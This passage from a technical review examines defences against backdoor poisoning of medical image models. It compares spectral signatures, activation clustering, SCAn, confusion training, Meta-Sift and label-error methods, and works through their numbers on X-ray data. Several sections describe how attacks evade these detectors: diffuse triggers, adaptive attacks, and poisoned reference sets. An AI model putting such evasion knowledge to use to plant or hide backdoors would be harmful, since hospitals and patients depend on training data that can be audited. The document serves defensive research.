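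Tamang doesn't say where the films were taken, which matters even more. Descriptions of the collection usually trace it to a single children's hospital in Guangzhou. If that is correct, the test left out the main difficulty with pooled hospital data, because there was no second hospital whose films could form their own cluster. In the earlier invented example, one hospital supplied 18% of the "no finding" films. A cluster of that size would fall below Tamang's 35% limit, so the method would flag healthy films.

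The attack results also call for some caution, because one of the five X-ray models trained with 10% poison had an accuracy of only 46.8% on ordinary films, worse than if it had answered "pneumonia" every time. Tamang doesn't know why. An ordinary accuracy test would have exposed that model without any poison detector. The other four averaged 82.8%, compared with 86.6% for models trained without poison.

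### A decline that comes from the scoring

The spectral AUROC on the X-rays falls from 0.986 to 0.894 as the poisoning rate rises. Nearly all of this fall occurs because ranking each class separately limits the AUROC, as explained earlier, rather than because more poison makes the method worse.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, 235 of the 1,449 films labelled "normal" are poisoned. If the spectral method worked perfectly, it would put all 235 at the top of that class, with percentile ranks from about 84% to 100% and an average of 92%. The "pneumonia" class contains no poison, but its films are also ranked from 0% to 100%, so about 8% of its 3,259 films would rank above a typical poisoned film. The clean films in the "normal" class would all rank below the poisoned ones. The best possible AUROC over all 4,473 clean films is therefore 0.941, and the experiment measured 0.940.

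The same reasoning gives a maximum for every setting. In reverse, it also gives an estimate of the AUROC within the target class alone, where comparing ranks is fair. The last two columns below are calculated from Tamang's counts and averages and are not results in the preprint.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Contamination | Reported AUROC | Highest possible | Within the target class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
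| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 1.00 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.58 |

On the X-rays, then, the spectral method separated poisoned from clean films almost perfectly at every rate.

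This also changes the case for fusion. In Tamang's published numbers, the fused score beats the spectral score on X-rays at every rate, but the spectral score had almost no room to improve within the poisoned class. The clustering flag marks films in that class only, so adding it lifts the flagged films above the pneumonia films that had outranked them. Nearly all of the gain comes from restoring information that the ranking had discarded. An auditor could probably get the same benefit by keeping the raw spectral scores, or by first working out which class to search, as SPECTRE does.

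Two other disappointing figures have the same cause. In one run at 5% poison that Tamang describes in detail, the auditor flags the 235 films with the highest spectral ranks and catches only 31.1% of the poison. Those films are roughly the top 5% of each class, so only about 73 of them come from the "normal" class. Even if all 73 are poisoned, that is only 31.1% of 235.

The preprint also tests an agreement rule, which flags a film only if clustering flags it and its spectral rank is in the top 10% of its class. In the same run, this rule caught 61.7% of the poisoned films, while clustering alone caught all of them. That was the most the rule could catch, because 235 of the class's 1,449 films were poisoned and the rule could flag only 145. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the "normal" class would hold 471 poisoned films and the rule could flag only about 168, so it could catch at most 36% of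 them, however good the two methods were.

### Half the class on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 at 10% poison is different because the scoring explains only part of the failure. Within the target class, the spectral method ranked a poisoned image above a clean one only about 58% of the time. The half-way failure described earlier would produce this result, but the preprint doesn't report the direction v or the unsquared projections needed to confirm it.

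Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. If k-means split the target class correctly, each cluster held half of the class, which was over the 35% limit for flagging. Tamang didn't check whether the clusters matched the poisoned and clean images, so the method may have separated them without flagging the poisoned ones, or it may not have separated them at all. Because clustering added no flags, the fused score was the same as the spectral score.

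The 35% limit nearly caused the same failure at a lower poisoning rate. At 5% poison, contamination was 33%, and clustering caught 96.0% of the poisoned images. A poisoning rate of about 5.4% would have pushed contamination past the limit. Raising the limit would help with heavily poisoned classes, but it would also produce more false alarms because clean classes often split almost evenly.

### False alarms on clean data

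Clustering raised false alarms in two of the five runs on clean CIFAR-10. It flagged 1,731 images in one and 1,499 in the other, or 3.5% and 3.0% of the dataset. All five runs used the same data and differed only in their random starting point.

Tamang doesn't explain these alarms, but they may all have come from one class. Each clean class has 5,000 images, so a single class that split 35/65 in the first run and 30/70 in the second would give almost exactly these counts, and both smaller clusters would fall just within the limit. If so, the false alarms covered about a third of one class rather than being scattered through the dataset, and an auditor who deleted those images would have damaged the model's training for that class.

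In an archive of 100,000 images, the same rates would produce about 3,000 to 3,500 false alarms. Checking these against the hospital's records would take 250 to 290 hours at five minutes per image. If the archive also held 100 poisoned images and clustering caught them all, only about 3% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

Retraining the network is an easier first check. On the poisoned datasets below the size limit, clustering caught a similar share of the poison in every run, while the false alarms appeared in only two of the five runs. An alarm that disappears after retraining is probably not worth 250 hours. But retraining would not help with a cluster caused by a hospital's scanner, which is a real feature of the data and could appear every time.

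### Explanation maps

An explanation map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's prediction. If a model labels a brain slice "tumour" but the map highlights the empty background, something is wrong.

Nikulins and colleagues compared three ways of making such maps. For the change to the black background, the simplest method, Saliency, showed that the model was relying on the background, even on a slice with a real tumour and no trigger. This is useful to an auditor who doesn't have the trigger. Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient highlighted other regions instead. All three methods highlighted the pen marks. For the distorted slices, the maps were unstable, probably because the distortion overlapped with anatomy that the model also uses.

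The researchers checked the maps on 25 test images per trigger by removing or restoring pixels in order of their supposed importance and measuring how the model's confidence changed. In the pen-mark experiment they replaced removed pixels with white, but the model classified a completely white image as malignant with 100% confidence, which makes that check harder to interpret. They report no detection or false-alarm rates, so the experiment shows that a map can reveal a trigger but not how often it would.

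Feng and colleagues had already shown that an attack can evade this kind of inspection. On their skin-lesion models, Grad-CAM maps highlighted the trigger in three older attacks, including one that used a white square. When they used their own trigger, which is spread over the whole image, the map looked much like a clean model's.

Maps can't show who created a pattern, and neither can a search of the files alone. If clinicians had drawn pen marks mainly on malignant lesions, a model trained on correct labels could also learn to rely on the marks, and the map would highlight the same ink. Someone also has to look at the maps, which is practical for a few dozen images but not for 100,000.

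### Testing the model and altering the image

Other defences try to detect or disable a backdoor in the trained model. None of those tested on medical images identifies the poisoned training images, but they could give an auditor reason to search for them.

Feng and colleagues ran three detection methods on their skin-lesion models. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that would make the model assign any image to a given class, and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small patch. Its anomaly score was 2.56 for the white-square attack, above the threshold of 2. The other three attacks scored between 1.26 and 1.89, so it missed them. STRIP mixes a suspect image with several clean ones and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same, as it would if a strong trigger controlled it. It detected the white square and a visible overlay, but neither of the two invisible attacks.

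The third defence, fine-pruning, removes the units of the network that respond least to clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. Once it had removed 40% of the units in a layer, the white square worked less than 10% of the time. The attack designed by Feng and colleagues still worked more than 90% of the time with 80% removed. As with the attacks on photographs, a defence that works well against a white square may work badly against a subtler trigger, and Tamang's test used only a white square.

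Blurring, compressing or adding noise to an image before the model sees it might destroy a faint trigger. Khan and colleagues tested four such treatments on their image-text models. On one chest X-ray collection, the treatments reduced attack success against MedCLIP from 99.6% to between 52% and 64%. Against BioMedCLIP on the same collection, three of the four left attack success above 88%. The fourth, which moves pixels around at random, reduced it to 57% but also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 84% to 49%. On one collection of tissue images, the same treatment raised attack success from 82% to 99%.

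Khan and colleagues also found that the image-text models' representations of triggered images didn't form a single cluster. They suggest that clustering methods which examine only the image may work less well against such attacks, but they didn't test one. Their suggestion is plausible because the attack never changes the part of the model that processes images. Saha and colleagues' attack on photographs also left the earlier layers unchanged, and spectral signatures mostly failed to detect it.

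Their own defence, DePLe, trains a new prompt while pushing it away from the suspect one. It gave the lowest attack success of the five defences in nine of the twelve combinations, but its attack success rates ranged from 5% to 67%. Some of the remaining success may be ordinary error. With MedCLIP on a pneumonia collection, for instance, the repaired model gave the attacker's answer for 33% of triggered images, but it was also wrong about 32% of images with no trigger. DePLe leaves the large model unchanged and doesn't require the auditor to know the trigger, but the auditor needs a small set of labelled images they know to be clean.

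## Trusted reference data: which methods need it and whether hospitals can supply it

Like DePLe, several detectors for poisoned training data work only if the auditor already has some clean images. A trusted reference set can show how clean images normally vary, which the suspect dataset can't do reliably. That might stop a detector from flagging the effects of a hospital's scanner as an attack, if someone can assemble a set that is actually clean.

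### What each method must be given

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE require an upper bound on the amount of poison but no clean images. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* presents clustering as the first way to find backdoor poison without trusted data. Some earlier defences assumed a trusted set of 10,000 to 60,000 handwritten digits. But clustering assumes the attacker has poisoned less than half of a class, since otherwise the smaller cluster would be the clean one. The paper also acknowledges that auditors would ideally use a clean dataset to set the silhouette threshold, and it suggests a range for those who don't have such a dataset.

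Four other methods differ in the reference data they require. SCAn, introduced in *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), needs clean images with correct labels. Confusion training, from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), needs clean images but not their labels. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tries to extract a clean set from the poisoned data. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) claim in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* that their scaling method needs neither clean data nor a threshold.

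The table ranks the methods from the least to the most that an auditor has to supply.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | What it assumes about clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling with a mask | Only the dataset | Predictions change when the image gets much brighter |
| Meta-Sift | The number of images to select | Clean images predict one another's labels better than they predict those of poisoned images |
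| Activation clustering | A cut-off for cluster size or silhouette score | A clean class does not contain a small, distinct group |
| Spectral signatures, SPECTRE | An upper bound on the poison | Activations vary little in every direction, or follow a bell curve |
| Confusion training | Clean images, labels optional | The reference set covers the normal links between images and labels |
| SCAn | Clean images with labels | Images vary in the same way in every class |

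A method near the top isn't necessarily safer to use, because a method that needs less from the auditor relies more on its assumption about clean data, and hospital data may not meet that assumption.

### SCAn: comparing one group with two

Tang and colleagues built SCAn to detect their own attack, which targets images from a single source class. The attacker adds a trigger to some of these images and relabels them. The attacker also adds the trigger to a few "cover images" from other classes but keeps their correct labels, so the model learns to respond to the trigger only in images from the source class. On traffic signs, with 2% relabelled images and 0.1% cover images, the attack succeeded on 97% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes.

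This attack makes the poisoned images harder to separate from the rest of the target class. SCAn therefore compares each class with the way images vary across all classes. It treats an image's activations r as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε,

where μ is the same for every image in a class and ε is the variation between images. For faces, μ would represent the person and ε the pose, expression and lighting. The method has five steps.

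1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its activations for both the suspect images and the clean reference set.
2. Use the reference set to estimate the covariance of ε, the pattern of normal variation within a class.
3. Describe each suspect class as one group with that covariance.
4. Describe the same class as two groups with that covariance, by assigning images to groups at random, estimating the two centres, reassigning the images, and repeating until the groups settle.
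5. Calculate how much better the two-group description fits, and flag a class if its improvement is extreme compared with those of the other classes.

The improvement, J, is the images' total squared distance from a single centre minus their total squared distance from the centres of their own groups. Distances count for less in directions where clean images vary a lot, which could help with hospital data. In the invented class of 400 films, k-means split off one hospital because that lowered the average squared distance by 7.4, while splitting off the poison would have lowered it by only 5.7. If SCAn's reference set contained the same mix of hospitals, the variance in the hospital's direction would be 8.84 instead of 1. The improvement from splitting off the hospital would then fall to about 0.9, and the poison would stand out clearly.

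Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with activation clustering, setting each method's threshold to catch 95% of the classes poisoned by their new attack. On traffic-sign images, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes, and activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0% and 21.1%.

SCAn's main experiments used 10% of each dataset as the reference set, but the method still worked with 0.3%, which for MIMIC-CXR would be about 1,100 films. SCAn needs more clean data when more classes are attacked at once. With a 1% reference set, it began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker targeted eight or more, and it needed 18% of the data to handle attacks on 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes.

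Tang and colleagues assume that variation follows the same distribution in every class, as lighting might for traffic signs. Medical data can violate this assumption. If most pneumothorax films come from one hospital's portable machine and most normal films from another hospital, the two classes vary differently even without an attack.

The last step also can't work with only two classes. SCAn calculates how far each class's J, after a standard rescaling, lies from the median of all classes. It divides this distance by 1.4826 times the median distance, and flags the class if the result exceeds about 7.4. With two classes, both are equally far from the median, so both score 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however heavily one is poisoned. A task such as "pneumonia" against "normal" would need a different rule.

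### Confusion training: making the model forget the disease

Qi and colleagues argue that earlier detectors are too passive because they train a model in the ordinary way and rely on the poison leaving a trace. Their method, confusion training, changes the training so that the model loses what it has learned about normal images but keeps the backdoor.

1. Train a network on the suspect data as usual.
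2. Continue training on batches of suspect images with their given labels, together with batches of reference images with random wrong labels. Give the wrongly labelled batches more weight, and draw new wrong labels each time.
3. Discard some of the suspect images that the network now fits worst, and repeat the training on the rest.
4. Identify the classes likely to be targets, and flag the images in them whose given label the final network still predicts.

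If the reference set contains ordinary chest films, their wrong labels make it hard for the network to connect the appearance of the lungs with a diagnosis. None of these films contains the attacker's bright square, so the wrong labels don't weaken the link between the square and "no finding". The network can still predict the labels of the poisoned films, but it gets most of the others wrong.

The reference images need no expert labels. The network from the first step supplies approximate labels, which are needed only to make sure that the random labels are wrong. This matters for hospitals because exporting films costs much less than having experts read them.

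The default reference set for CIFAR-10 had 2,000 images, compared with 50,000 in the training set. Against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on traffic signs, confusion training found at least 94% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged no more than 3.5% of clean images. The table shows the share of poison that three methods found in the hardest tests. Qi and colleagues had designed the two adaptive attacks earlier to defeat latent separability.

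| Attack | Dataset | SPECTRE | SCAn | Confusion training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One source class | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| One source class | Traffic signs | 0% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Adaptive, overlay | CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 0% | 96.2% |
| Adaptive, overlay | Traffic signs | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Adaptive, patch | CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 0% | 96.0% |
| Adaptive, patch | Traffic signs | 0% | 0% | 94.2% |

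SCAn scored zero in the first row, although Tang and colleagues reported a near-perfect result for the same kind of attack. They used 1,000 relabelled images and 1,500 cover images, whereas Qi and colleagues tried to choose the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. That may explain the difference, but the score of zero still means that access to clean data doesn't guarantee detection.

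SPECTRE did much better on CIFAR-10 here than in the earlier tests of the two adaptive attacks, where it removed 6.9% of the poison from one attack and none from the other. The choice of network may explain the difference. Qi and colleagues found that a standard 18-layer network separated images poisoned by the overlay attack from clean ones much more clearly than a smaller 20-layer network did.

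How well confusion training works also depends on the network. It often failed with DenseNet121, which developers often use for chest X-rays. An auditor could clean the data with a different network and then train DenseNet121 on what remains.

When there are only two labels, a "random wrong label" is always the other label, so the network learns the normal rule in reverse. A pneumothorax film that software has labelled "no finding" by mistake fits this reversed rule. The method could therefore flag ordinary mislabelled films along with poisoned ones, and the auditor would still have to tell them apart.

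### When the reference set contains poison

Zeng and colleagues tested five defences that rely on trusted reference data after replacing a few clean examples in that data with poisoned or mislabelled ones.

| Defence and measure | Reference set | Bad examples | Result with clean set | Result with bad examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequency detector, poison found | 100 | 1 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
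| MNTD, AUROC for backdoored models | 1,000 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, attack success after repair | 1,000 | 30 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU, attack success after repair | 1,000 | 8 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net, accuracy after training on wrong labels | 100 | 20 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

One poisoned image per 100 in the reference set was enough to disable the frequency detector, which looks for unusual patterns of fine and coarse detail. This is probably because the detector learns what clean images look like from that set, so it learns to treat the trigger as normal if one of the images contains it.

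Neural Cleanse and I-BAU repair a backdoored model by training it further on reference images, some of which have a reconstructed trigger added. This should remove the model's link between the trigger and the target class, but poisoned images in the reference set restore it. Zeng and colleagues think these images harm I-BAU more because it adds the trigger to fewer images, so the poisoned ones outweigh them more easily.

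Wrong labels did less damage than triggers. When 20 of the 100 reference images were mislabelled, training with MW-Net still produced a model about 12 percentage points more accurate than training without a defence.

SCAn also seems less fragile. Tang and colleagues found that it still worked when up to 17% of the images in each class of its reference set were contaminated. It uses these images only to estimate a general pattern of variation, which a few bad images may not change much. How clean a reference set must be therefore depends on how the method uses it.

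### How far random sampling can go

If an auditor draws n images at random from a dataset in which a share p is poisoned, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% poison, a random reference set of 100 images would have a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned image, and one was enough to disable the frequency detector. A set of 1,000 would have about a 0.004% chance of being entirely clean. It would contain ten poisoned images on average, the number that reduced MNTD's AUROC to 0.628.

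Inspecting randomly selected films can improve on random selection alone, but it can miss poisoned images concentrated in a rare class. If an inspector who recognises every poisoned image finds none in 3,000 random films, solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 for the poisoned fraction p gives p ≈ 0.001. The inspector can then be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the dataset is poisoned. In a dataset of 100,000 films, that is up to about 100 poisoned films. If all 100 are labelled with a rare diagnosis that has only 100 genuine films, half the films with that label are poisoned.

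Human inspectors miss some poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies to check 16 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, one for each attack. Each version had 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned. Three people inspected each version, and each person saw only one.

The inspectors missed 8.3% of images with only a false label, and on average 10.8% of those with both a false label and an altered image. When the attacker altered only the image, the inspectors missed more than 86%, which is hardly better than guessing. They also flagged 9.1% of the clean images.

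At that false-alarm rate, inspecting 3,000 clean films would produce about 270 alarms, so an auditor would rarely find nothing suspicious. Even if further checks cleared every flagged film, the upper limit on the share of poisoned films would have to allow for those the inspectors missed. If inspectors recognise only 14% of poisoned films, that limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

Inspection also leaves some poison in a reference set. If 10% of 1,000 images were poisoned with both a false label and an alteration, inspectors with these error rates would accept about 818 of the 900 clean images and 11 of the 100 poisoned ones. The accepted set would still be 1.3% poisoned. Radiologists reading full-size films might do better or worse than data labellers looking at tiny photographs.

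### Sifting a clean set out of poisoned data

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to find a clean set without human inspection. They expect that a model trained on clean images should predict the labels of poisoned ones badly, so they look for the split of the dataset in which a model trained on one part has the largest possible error on the other.

Testing every split would be impossible, so each image gets a weight between 0 and 1. After one ordinary pass through the data, the algorithm provisionally updates the classifier on a batch of images, counting each image according to its weight. It then adjusts the small network that assigns the weights, so that images with large errors get lower weights, and updates the classifier again with the new weights. The algorithm repeats these steps for one more pass through the data.

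The algorithm repeats the procedure from several random starting points. It also randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs the images before assigning the final weights, because predictions for clean images tend to be more stable. It then builds the reference set by taking the same number of images from each class, choosing those with the highest average weights.

Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 in twelve attack settings, three times each, and none of the selected sets contained poison. Choosing the images with the lowest spectral scores gave between 20% and 167% of the poison expected from random selection. In one test with 5% poison, the frequency detector found 88.5% of the poison with a Meta-Sift set, nearly as much as with a truly clean set (89.3%) and about twice as much as with a random one (44.9%).

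Finding some clean images is much easier than finding all the poisoned ones. On traffic signs, when the attacker had altered only the images, Meta-Sift stayed highly accurate when selecting up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. Pal and colleagues found that it became less reliable when selecting 80% or more of the clean images.

These tests didn't include pooled hospital data, which could lead Meta-Sift to select a skewed reference set. A model trained on films from a large hospital may also predict poorly on films from a small one. The algorithm could then give the small hospital's films low weights and draw the set mostly from the large hospital. It could leave out films showing faint or unusual disease for the same reason. The resulting set might contain no poison and still be a poor standard for judging the rest of the data. Selecting equal numbers of films per diagnosis is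 a further obstacle, since a diagnosis with 40 films can't supply 100.

### Doing without clean data

The scaling method of Pal and colleagues multiplies an image's pixel values by each whole number from 2 to 12, capping them at the maximum brightness. This erases detail, which usually changes the model's prediction for a clean image. The prediction for a triggered image often stays the same because it depends only on the trigger.

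Brightening alone is unreliable because a bright trigger can vanish into a white background, while a dark object can keep its shape. Pal and colleagues therefore look for a mask that keeps the parts of the image where the trigger works. They first mark as suspect the images whose predictions mostly survive brightening. They then find a small mask that preserves the predictions for those images, apply it to the whole dataset, and repeat. The method flags an image if its prediction survives at more than half of the brightness levels, a threshold the auditor doesn't have to choose.

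On CIFAR-10, the method found between 88% and 100% of the poisoned images in seven attacks and wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of clean images. On two datasets with more classes, it flagged less than 1% of clean images. It largely failed against an eighth attack, which changes an image's overall style, with an AUROC of 0.575.

False alarms matter most when poison is rare. In the test with 0.3% poison, the method found about 90% of the 150 poisoned images but also flagged 12% of the clean ones, roughly 6,000, so only about 2% of the flagged images were poisoned. In a test on 200 ImageNet classes, the attack still succeeded 89.3% of the time after retraining, even though the method had found 93.5% of the poison.

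The assumption about brightness is questionable for radiographs. A white letter in a dark corner stays visible when the image is brightened, while the lungs fade to white. If a hospital's routine marker predicts the diagnosis, films with that marker could behave exactly like films with a trigger.

The newer methods described earlier still need either clean data or stronger assumptions. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering* (2026) and the test by Esfandiari and colleagues (2025) both depend on clean data, while Tamang's 2026 version of clustering depends on a size limit.

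### What it would take to label a reference set

A medical reference set can have errors in its pixels or its labels, and an expert reading mainly checks the labels. Experts may also disagree about the correct label. Johnson and colleagues' check of the MIMIC-CXR labels compared one radiologist with software, so it doesn't measure disagreement between radiologists. But it does show that label error rates can differ greatly between radiological findings, which can't be seen from a single overall rate.

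Several readers can correct one another's mistakes. If three radiologists are each wrong on 10% of films, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. But if half of each radiologist's errors come from films on which the disease is not visible, all three make those errors together and the vote is wrong on about 5.8%. Adding more readers can't bring the error rate below 5%.

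Biopsy or follow-up can settle some of these cases, but doctors order biopsies for patients who seem to need them, so a set made only of biopsy-proven cases would contain many suspicious lesions and few normal images. Even with accurate labels, it would be a poor guide to how normal images vary.

Panel reading also takes time, with three radiologists needing 300 hours in total to read 3,000 films at two minutes per film each. The CheXpert collection has 700 studies labelled by radiologists, which is enough for the smaller reference sets in these experiments. An inspector who found no errors in 700 randomly chosen studies could put an upper limit of about 0.4% on the error rate, compared with about 0.1% for 3,000.

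Rare diseases are difficult to sample, but experts can quickly read every film labelled with one. If 1% of films in a collection show a disease, a random reference set of 250 would contain two or three examples. But if the whole collection has only 40 films with that label, three radiologists could read them all in four hours. This would be a sensible use of their time, because an attacker needs few false labels to corrupt a small class. The radiologists would find labels that are visibly wrong, but not a faint trigger on correctly labelled films.

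### Judging one hospital by another

A correctly labelled reference set can still be unsuitable for another hospital's data. In the SCAn calculation above, the reference set contained films from both hospitals. If it came from only one, it would show a variance of 1 in the hospital's direction instead of 8.84. The improvement from splitting off the second hospital would return to 7.4, compared with 5.7 for the poison, and SCAn would choose the wrong group.

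Confusion training could fail similarly. Suppose hospital B's portable machine prints a "P" on its films, and most of those films show a pneumothorax. A reference set from hospital A contains no "P", so training on that set with wrong labels wouldn't break the link between the marker and the diagnosis. The network would still predict "pneumothorax" for B's marked films, and the method would flag them as poison. Adding some of these films to the reference set should weaken the link and reduce the false alarms.

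The same remedy can hide an attack. The trigger in *BadToken* was the "L" that commonly marks the left side of an X-ray. If the reference films also carry that letter, confusion training would weaken the link between the "L" and the attacker's chosen output, and the poisoned films could then escape detection. Whether to include a marker in the reference set depends on where the marker came from, which no one can tell from the images alone.

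### What a hospital's own archive can supply

A hospital can take a reference set from its own picture archive. If the poisoning happened after export, for instance in a copy on a file-sharing site, the archived films should be free of it. They also show the normal variation among the hospital's own scanners and patients. For confusion training, the hospital could export 2,000 films without paying anyone to read them. Where labels are needed, staff can look up later scans, biopsy results and discharge diagnoses that a public dataset leaves out.

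The archive helps less against an attacker with access to the hospital's systems. Staff could alter images before or after storage, and a trigger planted in a CT scanner's measurements, as in Yang and colleagues' attack, would be in the archived image too. The archive also does not correct a radiologist's original mistake or provide many examples of a disease the hospital rarely sees.

Reference films from one hospital cover only that hospital's data, so a developer who pools data from ten hospitals would need films from each. Public collections usually don't come with access to the original archive, so an auditor may have to use Meta-Sift, which needs no clean data, or rely on a small reference set that experts have checked.

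### Using a small or imperfect set

A small reference set can still be useful. When Qi and colleagues reduced the set for confusion training from 2,000 images to 250, the method found at least 84% of the poisoned images in each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. After retraining, none of the attacks succeeded more than 5.2% of the time on average. The smaller set led the method to wrongly flag more clean images, up to 21% of them, but the retrained models were still more than 91% accurate. Losing a fifth of the clean images would matter more for a rare disease than it did for CIFAR-10's large classes.

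Some uses of reference data also tolerate a little contamination. An auditor could run a detector on archived films to measure how often it raises an alarm, or to choose a silhouette threshold that suits the hospital's scanners. One poisoned film in 100 would barely change either result.

For a fragile method such as the frequency detector, the auditor could divide the reference films into groups, run the method once with each, and take a majority vote. If one film in a set of 1,000 is poisoned and the auditor makes ten groups of 100, nine groups are clean and the vote would outweigh the bad one. With ten poisoned films, only three or four groups would be clean on average, and the vote would probably fail. Nobody seems to have tested this on medical images, but it would require little beyond computing time.

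## Experiments in finding mislabelled medical images

A hospital that can pay experts to read a few hundred films could have them build a reference set or recheck the labels most likely to be wrong. The second option requires a way to rank labels by how suspect they are. Backdoor detectors are poorly suited to this because they look for a group of images that share a trace, and accidental labelling errors are often scattered.

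Suppose a film shows an obvious pneumothorax but is mislabelled "no finding". If similar films have correct labels, the network can fit the wrong label only by memorising that film, which usually takes longer than learning a common pattern. The film's training loss stays high until the network memorises it. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the film's label. It is 0.1 if p is 0.9, and 3.0 if p is 0.05.

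The 20 films with the attacker's bright square are different because a single rule, "square means no finding", fits them all. Once the network has learned that rule, it might give their labels a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. Sorting from highest loss to lowest would then put the honest error near the top of the list and the poisoned films near the bottom. The poisoned films could have higher losses if the network has only partly learned the backdoor, but a low loss doesn't show that a film is clean.

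### Confident learning

The best-known method for finding label errors comes from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*. It has four steps.

1. Split the dataset into four parts. For each part, train a network on the other three and record the probabilities it gives to every label for the images it hasn't seen.
2. For each label, average the probability that the networks give it across all images with that label. This average is the label's threshold.
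3. Count an image towards a label if its probability reaches that label's threshold. If it reaches more than one, choose the most probable label.
4. Flag the image if it counts towards a label other than its own.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 radiographs are labelled "pneumothorax" and 800 are labelled "no finding". The thresholds are 0.70 for "pneumothorax" and 0.90 for "no finding".

| Given label | Counts as pneumothorax | Counts as no finding | Counts as neither | Total |
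|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumothorax | 108 | 12 | 80 | 200 |
| No finding | 25 | 475 | 300 | 800 |

The method flags 12 + 25 = 37 films. The separate thresholds matter because networks are often more confident about common labels. The method flags a film labelled "no finding" if the network gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.75, but it does not flag a film labelled "pneumothorax" if the network gives "no finding" the same probability.

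The table also gives an estimate of the total number of errors. Among the films that count towards either label, 12 of 120 pneumothorax labels (10%) and 25 of 500 "no finding" labels (5%) look wrong. Applying these rates to all the films gives 20 + 40 = 60 errors. One version of the method then flags the 20 pneumothorax films and 40 "no finding" films whose given labels have the lowest probability.

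Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under certain conditions. The network's probabilities can be inaccurate, but only within limits. Films that truly show a pneumothorax must be more likely to get that label than films that don't. The chance of a labelling error must also depend only on the true diagnosis. Hospital data often breaks this condition, since a faint pneumothorax is easier to miss than a large one.

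In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% or 40% of labels deliberately changed, the standard version of confident learning found 84% to 91% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 78% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. Northcutt and colleagues also checked 500 flagged ImageNet images by hand and found a problem with 58% of them, although these problems included overlapping categories and images showing several objects. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) warns that confident learning can miss many errors when wrong labels have degraded the network it relies on.

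### Ranking films for expert review

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, tested a loss-based ranking on 26,684 chest radiographs. Each radiograph had one label that software extracted from its written report and a later one from radiologists, who looked for opacities that suggest pneumonia. The researchers treated the radiologists' labels as correct. About 2,100 of the software's labels differed from the radiologists', and the researchers flipped about 1,250 more at random, which made 12.6% of the labels wrong.

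Their score for a film is

−ln p − H,

where H is the entropy of the network's prediction, a measure of how undecided it is. If the network gives the film's label a probability of 0.05, the score is 3.00 − 0.20 = 2.80. At 0.40, it is 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.25. Subtracting H moves ambiguous films down the list, because experts may need several readings to settle them. It made less difference with only two labels, so the main test on radiographs left it out and ranked films by loss alone.

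This test simulated the re-reading of films rather than having radiologists do it. The simulation drew each new reading from probabilities based on the radiologists' earlier confidence, and continued until one label had a majority. Ranking the films brought the share of correct labels to 90% with a third of the readings that random selection needed.

This is a modest achievement, because 87.3% of the labels were correct at the start and reaching 90% means correcting only about a fifth of the errors. For the roughly 13,300 films in the simulation, random selection would need about 3,200 readings to do this, if a correct label takes one reading to confirm and a wrong one takes two. The ranking would need a third as many, about 1,100, which would save about 70 hours at two minutes per reading. Each remaining error would probably take more readings to find, since the ranking puts the clearest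 ones first.

A network can also memorise wrong labels, which hides them from a loss-based ranking. In a test on photographs with 15% wrong labels, an ordinary network ended up predicting 45.5% of the wrong labels. Co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each selects low-loss images for the other to learn from, reduced this to 26.8%. Learning a representation from the images without labels and then fitting a simple classifier to it reduced the figure to 12.6%.

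Two newer methods follow each image throughout training. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) uses the sequence of losses to choose retinal photographs for senior doctors to review. Its test reversed 648 labels among 10,788 images. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tries to separate wrong labels from difficult cases in medical data. Entropy tends to fall steadily for correctly labelled images, but it can stay high for both mislabelled images and hard, correctly labelled ones, so the method also tracks whether the network's prediction matches the label over time. This could help with a faint pneumothorax if the network tends to predict the right diagnosis, but not if it consistently misses the disease.

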